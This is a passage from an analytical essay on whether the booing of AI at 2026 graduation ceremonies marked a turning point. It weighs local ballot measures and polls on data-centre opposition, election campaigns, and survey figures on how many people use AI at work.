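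More than half of the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five communities there, including Granville and Piqua, that banned data centres outright, and four more that banned those using over 25 megawatts. All seven measures in Illinois went against data centres. One Wisconsin community decided to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

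Forty out of 41 overstates the national mood, because people mostly organize votes on data centres where they already object to them. But candidates also campaigned on the subject in statewide races. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the newly elected Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums. Its headline gives data centres a lot of credit, though Democrats did well almost everywhere that night and some of these candidates would surely have won without mentioning the issue.

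Graduates don't feature in the reasons people gave for these votes. The worries Trapnell lists are about water, electricity, land and noise. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that many Americans now judge data centres by what it is like to live near one. In Texas the argument was partly about schools. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes an El Paso campaigner who said rural voters understood that the people closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers". The state's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion.

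Opinion on data centres changed fast in 2026, which makes it the best candidate for a turning point. Opposition rose 12 points between Annenberg's two surveys, far more than chance could explain. A Heatmap Pro poll in August found that three-quarters of registered voters would oppose a data centre near their home. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that this was a 33-point swing in a year, as electricity bills rose. It also reports that more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres. New York and Texas had also paused permits for large data centres by August, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

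The evidence ties the rise in opposition to data centres only loosely to May. Annenberg's two surveys were about four months apart and can't show when in that period the rise happened. Seb Wride, whose firm Public First polled Americans in August, said in a report by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, that opposition had grown fast "since the start of the year". He also thought it reflected "growing concern about AI in general". If so, the graduates might have played a part. But general concern about AI hardly changed between Annenberg's surveys, so it can't easily explain a jump in opposition to data centres over the same months.

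Polls differ on whether young people lead the opposition. In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were the most opposed to a local data centre, at 70 percent. In YouGov's poll, taken about two weeks after Schmidt's speech, they were the least opposed, at 50 percent compared with 62 percent of older adults. Annenberg interviewed only 213 people under 30, so its figure is uncertain, but the 20-point gap between the polls probably has another cause as well, such as the wording of the questions. If the boos had turned the class of 2026 and their friends against data centres, YouGov's poll should have shown at least some of that shift.

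Big Technology deserves some credit for predicting that politicians would take up data centres, which they did two years earlier than it expected. The forecast was fairly safe, though, because when the article appeared Maine's legislature had already passed a moratorium and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez were asking for one. The "kill switch" forecast is harder to judge before the 2028 campaign has properly begun.

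### AI at work

If May had been a turning point in behaviour, people might have started to use AI less. Before that, use was rising quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults using AI daily for work rose from 15 percent in April 2025 to 23 percent that November, while the share who never used it for work fell from 58 to 45 percent.

The growth seems to have continued since, though more slowly than the industry would like. In December *Fortune* cited Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses used AI and that use at work was rising gradually. A Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026 found that 16 percent of employees used AI at work every day. That is lower than NORC's figure from the year before, but Gallup and NORC asked different groups different questions, so the comparison doesn't show a decline.

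One result does look like a retreat. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of adults who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22 percent in the spring to 16 percent in the summer, and the share who hadn't used it at all rose from 16 to 21 percent. Both changes are larger than expected from chance. The drop in near-daily use was steepest among adults under 30, from 25 to 14 percent, and many of them had finished classes by then.

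Daily use also fell among people over 65, so the end of term can't be the whole explanation. The drop doesn't look much like a boycott either, since the same respondents hadn't become more negative about AI. Holidays may have contributed, or people may have counted their use differently the second time. Another survey next spring, at the same time of year as the first, would help settle this.

Employers had their own reasons to keep adopting AI regardless of the boos, above all the hope of saving money. The people known to have reacted to the boos were mostly those who speak for technology companies. Brad Smith of Microsoft cited them in his 10 June essay, and Sundar Pichai avoided the subject at Stanford. PR Daily told its readers to "listen to those boos" and warned that labelling a product "AI-powered" no longer impressed anyone.

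These reactions are a small but real change in behaviour, and they make the threshold theory harder to test. If speakers avoid mentioning AI, graduates won't have occasion to boo it, however low their thresholds have fallen. Many universities hold ceremonies in December, and the speakers there will have to decide whether to bring it up.
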